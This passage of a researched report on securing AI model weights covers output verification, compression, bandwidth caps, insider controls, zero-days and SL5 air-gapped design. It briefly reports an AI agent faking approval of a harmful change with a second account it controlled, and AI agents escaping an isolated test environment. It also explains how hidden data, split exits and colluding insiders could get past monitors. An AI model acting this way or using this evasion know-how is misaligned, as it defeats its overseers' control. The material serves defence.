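In the proposed system, a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated verification server reruns a random sample on a trusted copy of the model, and security staff investigate any mismatches. Because the server already has the complete answer, it can check every token in one pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer.

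Even untampered answers don't always match the verifier's exactly, because small rounding differences can change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens were uncertain for this reason. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only where the verifier would accept more than one token. If the verifier would accept n tokens at a position, the choice there can carry at most log₂(n) bits. Two acceptable tokens can carry one bit, compared with about 17 bits for a free choice among 100,000.

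Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest model, the method limited an attacker to less than 0.5 percent of the information the text could carry, with a false-positive rate below 1 percent. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a provider that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This estimate assumes the attacker copies the model at full size, and fourfold compression would cut the time to about 50 days.

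The verification server can check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If one message in a hundred contains hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. Staff would need a larger sample to see a pattern, and a sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100 messages with hidden data.

These limits hold only if the logs are complete, the verification server is uncompromised, and the attacker can't predict which answers the server will check. The attacker must also have no control over the seeds, because the choice of seed can carry data while each answer still looks correct. The method covers only model-generated text. To check a research job's graph or data file this way, the company would have to rerun the job and get the same result, which is often expensive and sometimes impossible.

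In October 2026 Anthropic announced a prototype for "inference verification" (formerly "provable inference") that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which lets it detect changes to the text in transit. The signatures had already caught one very rare, harmless fault. This is good evidence that a large developer can run such checks on live traffic, but not that they would catch a skilled attacker, because the announcement includes no leak rate and no results from an attempted theft. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) continues work on detection outside the company.

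### Making legitimate text smaller

A company can also set a lower cap if it shrinks the text it has to send out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to do this. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored both this study and the one on checking answers.

The first method compresses text without losing any of it. The sender and receiver run the same small language model, which predicts each next token. The sender uses fewer bits for tokens the model rated as likely and more for unlikely ones, and the receiver uses the same predictions to recover the text. On a large set of chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size. Adding small extensions trained on particular subjects, with software choosing one based on the prompt, reduced it to 10 percent. Gzip, a common compression program, reached only 77 percent.

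Suppose a cluster sends out 100 gigabytes of gzip-compressed text a day. A better compression method would shrink the same text to about 13 gigabytes. If the company lowered its cap to match, stealing a 500-gigabyte copy of the model's weights would take 38 days instead of 5. The thief could also use the method, but would gain much less from it because weights are harder to compress than text.

The second method has the large model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible, then compresses the result. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced the text to between 3 and 4 percent of its original size. The shorter answer may leave out a useful explanation.

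In the third method, a small model drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, the large model returns one bit per question, and the small model revises its draft. The replies used between 0.06 and 0.4 percent as many bits as a full answer. Of the problems that the large model had solved and the small model had first failed, the small model then solved 23 to 72 percent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones.

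Those results are weaker than they look. On most of the easier tests, the small model improved about as much when it answered its own questions, so the large model's ten bits added little. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the large model's replies raised the success rate only from 6.5 to 7.9 percent. The large model was also given the correct answer, which it would not have in normal use.

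The exact method is the most useful of the three for a research cluster because researchers usually need the model's actual words. But if rounding differences make the two copies of the small model disagree even slightly, the receiver may be unable to decode the rest of the message. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that attackers can use the same methods to fit more stolen text under a cap.

### Extra exits and moving checkpoints

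A cap works only if it covers every exit. If a cluster has 20 outside connections, including backup links and an administrators' network, and each has its own cap of 1 megabit per second, an attacker could split the weights among them. The compressed copy could then leave in a little over two days instead of 46, without any connection exceeding its limit. The company therefore needs one combined limit, or at least a system that adds up the traffic from all exits, though neither would slow a person who carries out a drive.

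Legitimate checkpoint transfers are harder to accommodate. A researcher who needs to send a 2-terabyte checkpoint to another site would need the same 185 days as a thief. If the company raises the cap for every such transfer, the cap may be high most of the time. Training across several sites requires even more traffic.

A separate route for approved copies is safer. It can connect to one fixed destination, accept only encrypted checkpoints, and stay closed between transfers. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would use encrypted physical media to move anything too large for their cap. In either case, the company has to protect the approved route at least as well as the cap, because the cap doesn't slow down a thief who can use that route.

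### Code, keys and ideas

A cap that delays the theft of weights for months barely slows the theft of smaller assets. At 1 megabit per second, an attacker can copy out a 1-gigabyte code base in a little over two hours. A cap low enough to protect the code would stop most useful work, and no workable cap would protect a key.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems, are even harder to contain. They are spread across code, documents, messages, test systems and people's memories, so there is no single file to put behind a slow link. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal them and concluded that technical controls alone are not enough.

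They mainly recommend compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. They propose five levels of protection. The first two mostly extend ordinary company security and need-to-know rules. The third adds formal classification of secrets, separate network segments and measures against insiders. The top two may require isolated facilities and limits on remote work and travel.

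For example, a company could let one team know how it selects training data and another know how it adjusts the model during training. Only a few people would know both. A member of either team could still reveal something valuable in a five-minute conversation, but they couldn't reveal the whole training method.

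## Determined insiders with privileged access

Every control described so far is run by people. One administrator adds sites to the allowlist and raises the bandwidth cap, another decides who can read a checkpoint, and a security engineer approves exceptions. If one of them wants to steal the weights, they can start by making a routine change to a setting.

A determined privileged insider differs in kind from the other attackers because an administrator has authority over the container and the firewall. Administrators can attach the weight files to the container from outside, so they don't need to escape it as a malicious package would. They can also permit an upload that the firewall blocks, where an opportunist would give up. A stronger container or a shorter allowlist doesn't help, so the company has to limit the administrator's authority over both.

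### What each kind of authority can remove

| Authority over | What the holder decides | Controls the holder can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Where traffic may go and how fast | Default-deny egress, proxy filters, software bandwidth caps |
| Identity | Who has an account and what it may do | Limits on read access, and any approval rule that a second account can satisfy |
| Cluster scheduling | Where a job runs and what it can reach | Containers, virtual machines, dedicated hosts |
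| Storage | Who can read checkpoints and where copies go | Read restrictions, bans on public buckets |
| Code signing | Which software the machines with weights accept | Permitted interfaces, the signed-code rule of a weight enclave |
| Physical equipment | Who enters the room and what leaves it | Air gaps, hardware bandwidth caps |

The authority to change account permissions is the most dangerous one to leave with a single person, because that person can use it to give their own account most of the others, such as control of storage or the network.

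Insiders who control job scheduling usually also control the host machines that run the sandboxes. A container restricts the job inside it but not the host's administrator, who can normally read any data the job can, including model weights in memory.

Physical access is less useful to an insider if the company encrypts its drives and keeps the keys elsewhere, because a stolen drive is then unreadable. A running machine is harder to protect because it has to decrypt the weights to use them.

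### Two-party authorization

On a research cluster, two-party authorization should cover read access to weights, new network destinations, higher bandwidth caps and changes to code that runs beside the weights. It should also cover changes to the approval system, because the other requirements offer little protection if one administrator can turn that system off.

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company's two-person rule for weights also covers other sensitive resources. The company had set out a fuller design in October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps in its log of policy updates. Under that plan, staff would have no permanent high-privilege access to weights. To get temporary access, with the fewest permissions needed, they would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get an employee's approval. The time limit matters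 because permanent access, approved once, could continue for years after the person's job or loyalties have changed.

The rule has to require two people, not just two accounts. In the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, Jensen and Wang reported, the attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent proposed a harmful change to an open-source project and used a second account under its control to make the change look approved. Neither case involved an insider, but an administrator who can create accounts could do the same. A hardware key that the company hands to each employee in person makes this harder, as long as the administrator can't register new keys alone.

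Suppose, as before, that 40 people could steal the weights and one in a thousand is willing to in any year. Without the two-person rule, that means a theft about every 25 years. If a theft needs two willing people and willingness is independent, each of the 780 possible pairs has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing in any year, which means a theft about every 1,300 years.

However, the second person may approve a harmful request without understanding it. If approvers miss 5 percent of harmful requests, a lone thief succeeds about once every 500 years. If a refusal has no consequences, the thief can ask ten times, which gives a 40 percent chance that someone approves and a success about once every 60 years. In this example, careless approval is a much bigger problem than two thieves who happen to work together. The company should investigate refused requests and show approvers the exact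 change, not a one-line description.

The calculation underestimates the risk of collusion because it treats two insiders' willingness to steal as independent. A thief can choose an accomplice who is a friend or has money troubles, and a government can recruit both people.

Emergencies also weaken the rule. If storage fails overnight, one administrator may need to act before anyone else is awake. A company can allow this, but the emergency route should alert a different team immediately and close automatically after about an hour. While the route is open, the company can detect an insider's misuse of access but can't rely on the rule to stop it.

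### Separation of duties

Separation of duties divides the steps of a theft among different jobs, so nobody can carry out every step alone. In the example cluster, the storage team could control access to checkpoints but have no rights over the firewall. The network team could control the firewall but not read checkpoints. A third team could maintain the logs, and a fourth could manage accounts without being able to change its own members' permissions.

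Two-party authorization still matters when administrative rights are divided between teams, because each team can do damage within its own area. But it relies on approvers being careful, which they may not be on a busy day, whereas a network administrator with no rights over storage can't read the checkpoints at all.

The separation of permissions tends to weaken over time. An engineer who moves from storage to networking may keep the old permissions in case a former colleague needs help, and then has both kinds of access needed for a theft. The company should remove old permissions on the day of the move and regularly search for accounts that combine permissions it meant to keep separate.

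A director who manages both the storage and firewall teams may be able to undo their separation by ordering one to open storage and the other to open the firewall. Approvers for the most sensitive changes therefore need a different chain of command and the right to refuse a senior executive.

### Reviewed changes and protected logs

Administrators have traditionally changed a firewall's settings by logging in to it. A safer method is to keep the settings in a file. An administrator proposes an edit, a reviewer checks it, and an automated system signs the approved version. The firewall accepts only signed settings, so an administrator needs someone else's approval to allow traffic to a new destination.

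Anthropic planned in 2024 to define all new production infrastructure this way and have its security team review changes. The method works only if the company also removes direct access, because an administrator who can still log in to the firewall can skip the review. Whoever controls the signing key can also skip it, so using the key must require two people.

Logs help against this tier only if another team runs the system that stores them and nobody can delete records from it. An administrator may still be able to stop a machine from sending records, so the receiving team should treat a sudden stop as a security alert. Such logs let the company investigate a theft that would otherwise leave no trace, though perhaps only after the weights are gone.

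Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes an ambitious plan to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. This would make it much harder to hide a theft in routine work, but it would also give a lot of power to anyone who can decide what the AI ignores.

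Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI use did not yet cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. An AI agent deleted jobs on one such cluster, and the company noticed only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent made an honest mistake, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this. A malicious insider with the same unlogged access would also have left no monitoring record.

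Bait files are easy to add. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights. Nobody has a good reason to open them, so any access is worth investigating. This works against administrators only if a separate team places the files and doesn't tell the administrators which ones are fake.

### Permitted interfaces

A permitted interface reduces the number of people all these rules have to cover. When a researcher requests a fine-tuning run, the service checks that they are allowed to make this kind of request and saves the new model on the machines that hold the weights. The researcher gets back only test scores and a name they can use to refer to the new model in later requests.

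The protection depends on how narrow the service is. If researchers can use it to run any program beside the weights, the program can read them, and the interface does little more than control who logs in. The service should offer a fixed set of operations and limit what each one returns. Researchers will keep needing new operations, which someone has to build and review. Anthropic recognized part of this problem in its 2024 plans, which called for "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights." If the tool is unpleasant to use, researchers will ask for direct access.

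When researchers use model weights through an interface rather than reading them directly, the lab has to trust the engineers who maintain the interface, because one of them could add an operation that returns the weights. This is still a big improvement if 300 researchers lose read access and only ten engineers can change the interface's code, with a reviewer approving each change.

### One administrator, then two colluding

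Suppose that eight administrators in the example cluster each have full rights over storage, network and logs. If one of them decides to steal a checkpoint, that person can grant the access, allow the outbound transfer and erase the records without an accomplice, so none of the controls has any effect.

The company then moves the logs to another department and requires each of the eight administrators to get changes approved by one of the other seven. An administrator acting alone can now complete the theft only if the approver doesn't read the request carefully. Two colluding administrators can still approve each other's changes and complete it, although the logs will show what they did.

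Next, the company splits the eight into a storage team and a network team, and gives approval of both teams' changes to security staff who can't make changes themselves. A lone member of any of these groups is stuck. For two colluders, the result depends on which two they are:

- A storage administrator and a network administrator have no approver, so they can't change anything.
- A network administrator and an approver can open an exit, but neither of them can read the weights.
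- A storage administrator and an approver can read the weights, but they have to send them through an exit that already exists.

The last pair is the most dangerous. If researchers' jobs can upload to an outside site, these two insiders can try to use the same route. They can't raise the bandwidth cap of 1 megabit per second without a network administrator, and at that rate a compressed copy of the two-terabyte model would take at least 46 days to upload, which would give the log team time to notice.

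| Arrangement | One administrator | Two colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has full rights, including over logs | No effect | No effect |
| Outside logs, and any colleague can approve | Stops, if the approver is careful | Only reveals |
| Separate teams, independent approvers, outside logs and a cap | Stops | Stops two of the pairs, delays the third |

Three people, one from each group, could still open both storage and the network. The arrangement also assumes that nobody outside the three groups controls the identity system or can enter the machine room alone. These conclusions come from reasoning about permissions, and a company should test them by giving testers real administrator accounts, first one and then two with different rights. Anthropic's 2024 plans included simulated insider attacks by outside specialists, but the plans contain no results.

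### How few people should have access

RAND recommends reducing the number of people authorized to access model weights. The experts it consulted for its 2024 study disagreed about whether that number has to fall to the low tens.

The case for giving very few people privileged access is strongest when the company worries about collusion. Cutting the list from 300 people to 30 reduces the number of possible pairs by 99 percent, from 44,850 to 435. A short list also makes it practical to know each person well and notice when their behavior changes.

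Staffing is the main difficulty. A week has 168 hours, so a company needs at least five people working ordinary hours to have one on duty at all times. If it has separate teams for network, identity, scheduling and storage, plus a team of independent approvers, it needs about 25 people, not counting researchers. On-call staff could reduce that number, but a company with several clusters would need more.

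Limiting access to the low tens of people is therefore realistic only for a company where nearly all researchers work through a permitted interface. Without one, a strict limit would stop much of the research or push staff to share accounts, which would be worse than a longer access list. The risk also depends on what each remaining person can do alone. Fifty people who each need a second person's approval to copy the weights are probably a smaller risk than 15 who can each copy them unassisted.

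### How Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic's public documents are unusually specific about which insiders its protections are meant to withstand. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard applies to models that could meaningfully help someone trying to cause a catastrophe. The standard originally explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the insiders it was meant to stop. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

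The revised policy defined a basic insider risk as one from an insider with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. It defined a sophisticated insider risk as one from an insider who had persistent access to those systems or could request time-limited access.

Anthropic's standard defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access, not their skill. A researcher who knows nothing about security is sophisticated if they can request an hour on a machine with weights, while a skilled firewall administrator who can't request that access is basic. The standard covers basic insiders but not sophisticated ones, so its scope doesn't match the distinction between opportunistic and determined insiders. It excludes some opportunists and covers some people with real power over egress.

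The February 2026 report kept nearly the same definition. Anthropic's reason was that defending against these insiders would take more investment in security than it had so far achieved. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* left them out of scope again and added that no leading AI developer currently meets that standard. Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, models are improving faster than defenses, and stricter limits on legitimate use make stolen weights more attractive.

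Both reports list ten controls for weight security. Five of them do little against privileged insiders: hardware security keys, device authorization, approved-software lists for employee devices, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, and rules that reject requests from unknown networks. These controls mainly check that a real employee is using an approved device and approved software from an approved place. A malicious administrator passes all of these checks, though they are good defenses against an outsider with a stolen password.

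The other five controls are more relevant. Two-party approval can stop a lone insider, and network segmentation can stop one whose rights cover only part of the network. Bandwidth limits slow a theft, restrictions on cloud storage block some copies, and central monitoring can reveal the theft. How well these controls work depends on who can change them, which the published descriptions omit. In the August report, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

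Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. Anthropic believes that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the most privileged engineers and the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The recommendation covers theft, misuse of internal tools and unauthorized changes to models. But Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting the industry recommendations on its own.

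### The dispute over partner companies

Anthropic's models run in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka argued that this arrangement breached Anthropic's own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasoned that such a team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's support, could get physical access to a machine running Claude and extract the weights without much difficulty.

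Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Another Anthropic employee, identified in the thread as Holden, said instead that the May 2025 revision had put this threat out of scope. He considered people with authorized access a natural category, whoever employed them. He also doubted that the partners had teams for stealing from customers, or that their executives would approve such theft with AI at its current level.

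Habryka objected that hardly anyone would read "insiders" to include a cloud provider's staff. He estimated that the exception covered 2,000 to 3,000 people on Holden's reading, while he and others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Holden thought most of the people covered would be Anthropic's own staff and did not believe that thousands of partner staff had authorized access to weights. Neither gave a headcount, so these figures are only impressions.

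Part of the disagreement came from the policy's wording. It referred to access to "systems that process model weights," which could include a technician who services the machines. Holden later said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves and didn't know why the text said something else. He added that he understood partner staff without that authorization to be in scope, and believed Anthropic was well protected against them.

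That clarification narrows the exception but makes Anthropic's promise harder to keep. If the partners' technicians and managers are in scope, the defenses have to work against people who control the building. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design. Habryka answered that determined attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and noted that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centers would need to resist them. Public evidence doesn't show which of them is right about the machines that run Claude.

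Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year at about 6 percent, and he did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He mainly complained that readers couldn't tell whom the policy covered. He suggested an explicit exception for major cloud providers, a different word for the excluded group or, at least, a definition of "insider." Holden agreed to push for clearer text. The definition in the February 2026 report still doesn't mention partner staff.

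Another commenter pointed out that insider controls matter even if every insider is honest, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, which gives them all of that employee's access. If a company has no defense against a thousand of its own staff, it may not have much defense against an outsider who takes over any one of their accounts. Login checks make the takeover harder, but after it succeeds, only the controls that limit insiders remain.

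## State operators with zero-days

A state can take over an employee's account, as criminals do, or recruit the employee. It can also break the software that enforces the controls, which few other attackers can do reliably. A company can usually assume that a container will confine its job and a firewall will enforce its rules against a malicious package or an opportunistic insider, but a state with a stock of zero-days may have an exploit for either one.

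### Why software boundaries weaken

In the example cluster, five programs help separate an ordinary job from the weights and the internet: the hypervisor, proxy, package mirror, container runtime and graphics driver. The container runtime starts containers and sets their limits. The graphics driver passes work from jobs to the GPUs, and needs wide powers over the host machine to do it. Large programs nearly always contain mistakes that nobody has found yet.

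Code inside a container can escape through a flaw in the kernel, the container runtime or the graphics driver. Suppose an attacker has an independent 20 percent chance of knowing of a usable flaw in each. Any one flaw is enough, so the chance of escape is 49 percent. If the attacker had to defeat three separate boundaries one after another, with the same odds at each, the chance would be 0.8 percent.

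To steal the weights, an attacker needs a chain of working flaws or stolen passwords, one for each boundary on a single route in and back out, while the company has to block every possible chain. A patient attacker can also wait for a flaw to appear in the next version of the driver. According to an older study that RAND cites, the median zero-day goes undetected by anyone else for five years after an exploit developer discovers it.

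The software around AI models has serious flaws too. In January 2024, researchers revealed LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw that let a malicious process read private GPU memory, which might include model weights. RAND notes that four critical vulnerabilities in MLflow, a platform for managing machine learning experiments, came to light the same month. Critical vulnerabilities score at least 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and often let an outsider take control of a system.

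In 2025 attackers exploited flaws in the graphics software for two widely used families of mobile chips, Qualcomm's Adreno and Arm's Mali, before patches existed. Vendors have since patched both. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the flaws as ways out of a web browser's sandbox, which protects a device from hostile web pages much as a container protects a host from a hostile job. All the browser escapes the paper analyzed from that year went through the operating system or the hardware's own software rather than a general flaw in the sandbox. The Adreno and Mali attacks were on phones, so they are only indirect evidence about research clusters, but a container on a GPU machine depends on the same kinds of component.

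### How many zero-days attackers use

Charrier and colleagues work for Google's threat intelligence group, which counts the zero-days that attackers are known to have used.

| Zero-days used in real attacks | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| In operating systems, including phones | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Attributed to Chinese state-linked spies | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| Attributed to groups seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

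In 2025, 43 of the 90 zero-days were in products made for companies, the highest number and share so far. About half of those were in security and networking products such as firewalls. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups were in these or other devices at the edge of a network. Most such devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders on ordinary computers. A firewall that enforces default-deny egress may therefore be one of the first things a state attacks.

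Google could say who was behind only 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted as exploited in 2025, and it linked 18 of those 42 to commercial surveillance vendors, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. These companies sell spyware along with the exploits that install it. A government without skilled researchers can buy from them, so the ability to use zero-days already extends well beyond the few most capable states.

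The totals are a minimum because they include only flaws that somebody detected and disclosed. They don't show how many flaws a state holds in reserve. RAND points to a Chinese law under which people who find flaws must tell the state before the software's maker. It expects China's government to see most flaws reported from the country before a patch exists. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it for use.

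RAND treats an attacker with a large stock of zero-days as a different kind of threat. Software monitoring and a few extra layers of defense can defeat an attacker with two zero-days, but one with 50 can probably break the monitoring too.

Some thefts may help states find more flaws. In a 2025 campaign that Charrier and colleagues attribute to Chinese state-linked groups, the attackers targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code that they could search for new vulnerabilities. A bandwidth cap would not prevent a state from stealing an AI company's code, and a state that did this before trying to steal the weights would know much more about the defenses around them.

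### AI and the price of a flaw

On May 11, 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*). The attacker planned to use the exploit on a wide scale. Google's discovery of the flaw may have prevented this, according to the company's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*.

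One case doesn't establish a trend, but Google Threat Intelligence Group published broader figures in September in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that public disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the disclosed flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. These totals include flaws that attackers first used after a patch was available, so they are not comparable with the 90 zero-days above. Google also found that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

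The figures are strong evidence that people are finding flaws faster, but weaker evidence that attackers are using more zero-days. Google attributed the rise in attacks to the quick use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days." One of its analysts suggested to Greig that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Faster discovery also helps defenders, because a state can no longer use any flaw they find and patch first.

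If a cluster installs patches slowly, a recently patched vulnerability can be almost as useful to an attacker as a zero-day. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives production systems seven days to install a critical security update. If attackers need one day to turn the patch into an attack, a cluster that takes all seven is exposed for six. Long training runs lengthen the delay, since updating a kernel or driver usually means restarting the machine.

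Cheaper zero-days also narrow the gap between states and other attackers. RAND reported market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million per zero-day. At $500,000 each, a crime syndicate at OC3 with a $1 million budget could buy two, while an ordinary state operation at OC4 with $10 million could buy 20. If AI cut the price to a tenth, the syndicate could buy 20 as well. The state would still have advantages that AI doesn't provide, such as legal cover, the power to intercept communications, and agents already in place.

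In July 2026 AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated OpenAI test environment, which the evaluation group METR later investigated. Companies should therefore no longer assume that only a state would attempt a container escape. The verdict that a container stops a generic malicious package assumed that the package's author had no working exploit, and that assumption gets weaker every year. Running untrusted jobs in virtual machines, on hosts that never hold model weights, is a reasonable precaution even for a company that doesn't expect to resist a state.

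### Two, four and eight layers

To protect against unknown flaws, RAND recommends enough independent security layers that an attacker could not plausibly have flaws to get through all of them. It recommends two layers at SL3, which assumes an attacker who occasionally has a zero-day; four at SL4, which assumes one who has many; and eight at SL5, which assumes one who can produce them quickly.

RAND considers layers independent only if each one stays secure even when an attacker has completely defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the company has to treat the whole system as having failed.

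Many things that companies call layers don't count as separate ones. A container inside a virtual machine gives no protection once an attacker controls the hypervisor beneath it, so the two count as one layer at most. A firewall on its own hardware can count as another if nobody can reconfigure it from the host. A limited-bandwidth cable is a good candidate for a third.

The table shows what would happen if an attacker had the same chance of beating each layer and the layers were independent. RAND doesn't calculate how much protection a given number of layers provides.

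| Chance of beating any one layer | Two layers (SL3) | Four layers (SL4) | Eight layers (SL5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4 percent | 0.16 percent | 0.0003 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 6 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 90 percent | 81 percent | 66 percent | 43 percent |

Eight layers of software fail nearly half the time against an attacker who can beat almost any software. A ninth product of the same kind would barely help. The company needs some layers that a software flaw can't defeat, which is why RAND recommends hardware protections at SL4.

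### Hardware in place of software

RAND's SL4 recommendations don't rely on software or general-purpose computers at the points where a failure would expose the weights. Every connection into the protected area goes through specialized hardware that accepts only a few simple requests, such as a question for the model, and can't run arbitrary code, including any malicious program an attacker sends. Logs leave through a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, so an intruder can't go back and edit them.

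RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which a protected part of a chip decrypts the weights and shields them from the rest of the machine. The decryption key never leaves the chip, which runs only code the company has audited and signed. That code can output the model's answers but not the weights. An attacker who takes over the host's operating system would find only encrypted data. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was a promising next step, but in 2024 the GPU versions were not ready for production and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

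Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the host's main processor, not on the accelerator itself, to isolate memory and check code. The manufacturers' security claims also exclude physical attacks. New protections take years to design into a chip, so a company that wants them by 2028 has to influence its suppliers' plans well before then.

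Hardware has flaws too, and a company can't fix them with an overnight update. But a device with one simple job is small enough for experts to examine completely. For SL5, RAND wants the most important hardware components to be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that each design does what its specification requires.

### What an air gap leaves open

For SL5, RAND recommends keeping the weights on a completely isolated network during training and research. A state could then no longer use the internet to send commands to its malicious code or receive stolen data, however many zero-days it had. Public services can't be isolated this way because customers have to reach the model. For these services, RAND instead proposes a tamperproof device that stores the weights, runs the model and has no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

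An air gap is hard to maintain. Many classified government networks run software that constantly tries to reach the internet, to check that the network is still isolated. One of RAND's experts reported that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. A misconfigured device or a forgotten cable can cause one. An AI company whose staff are used to constant internet access is likely to make many of these mistakes. RAND recommends the same automatic test from SL4 upward.

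States have also crossed air gaps deliberately. Over a 15-year period, the security company ESET identified 17 malware families that used USB devices to reach isolated networks, and it suspected states were behind all of them. Many went unnoticed for years. RAND warns that an attacker might disrupt an important service, hoping that staff will connect outside equipment to repair it. Its SL5 benchmark therefore forbids such connections even while the system is down.

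Researchers have also sent data out of isolated computers using sound and radio signals. These channels are slow, and many experts consider them impractical for stealing a whole model, but they could carry an encryption key. That would help a state that had obtained an encrypted copy of the weights by some other means.

### From "not possible" to a draft standard

In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Sella Nevo, who led that study, wrote in a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against a leading state's top-priority operation. He proposed that the US government start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, then build full-scale secure data centers for tens of billions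 of dollars. He also wanted American intelligence agencies to attack important AI systems every quarter, using real zero-days and physical intrusion, because commercial testers can't reproduce what a state can do.

The main progress since then has been in planning. The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 and brought together about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators. Its draft standard of March 2026 focuses on measures that take years, such as those involving buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

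The design has two levels of isolation. The outer level is an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally using models. It can span several sites, joined by encrypted links. The inner level consists of the weight enclaves, which can't share a network connection, so large transfers between them must go on physical media.

An enclave accepts only tested and signed code, so researchers can't write and run code interactively inside it. An attacker might still combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the accelerator accept only approved sequences, or bundling operations into larger units that experts have checked as a whole. Both ideas need more development.

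Experiments that don't need the weights can run unreviewed code in sandboxes on the outer network. This keeps some of the speed of ordinary research and lets AI models write and run experiments themselves. An attacker who escapes a sandbox there is still outside the enclave and has no internet connection.

The last technical barrier is the hardware cap on data leaving an enclave. Staff can keep the cap low by processing results inside the enclave and exporting only what they need, such as a model's final answer without its intermediate reasoning.

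The draft also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level can enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The rooms follow US rules for handling intelligence secrets, with double-door entrances, shielding against stray signals and no wireless devices.

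### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. Companies lack the intelligence files and legal powers that governments can draw on, and privacy laws in US states such as California and Illinois may limit monitoring. This is probably the most serious weakness in the design, because an air gap gives a state attacker more reason to recruit an insider, which makes vetting more important.

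An isolated cluster still needs training data, software and research from outside, and a state could hide harmful material in any of them. Under the draft, incoming material stays in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review suspicious items. But no existing method reliably detects material that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model, so poisoned data could sabotage research even if the weights never leave the cluster.

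It is also unclear whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state. Thiergart and colleagues call for further analysis even of links protected by their paired encryption devices. The rule against linking enclaves could also prevent training one model across several sites.

Other gaps are more practical. The draft contains no specific bandwidth limit, and suitable accelerators may not arrive in time. A company's own security chief would certify its facilities, which may give outsiders less assurance than a government inspection. Until someone builds such a facility and a capable team attacks it, the only evidence that the design works is expert judgment.

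### Is SL3 enough, or is nothing enough?

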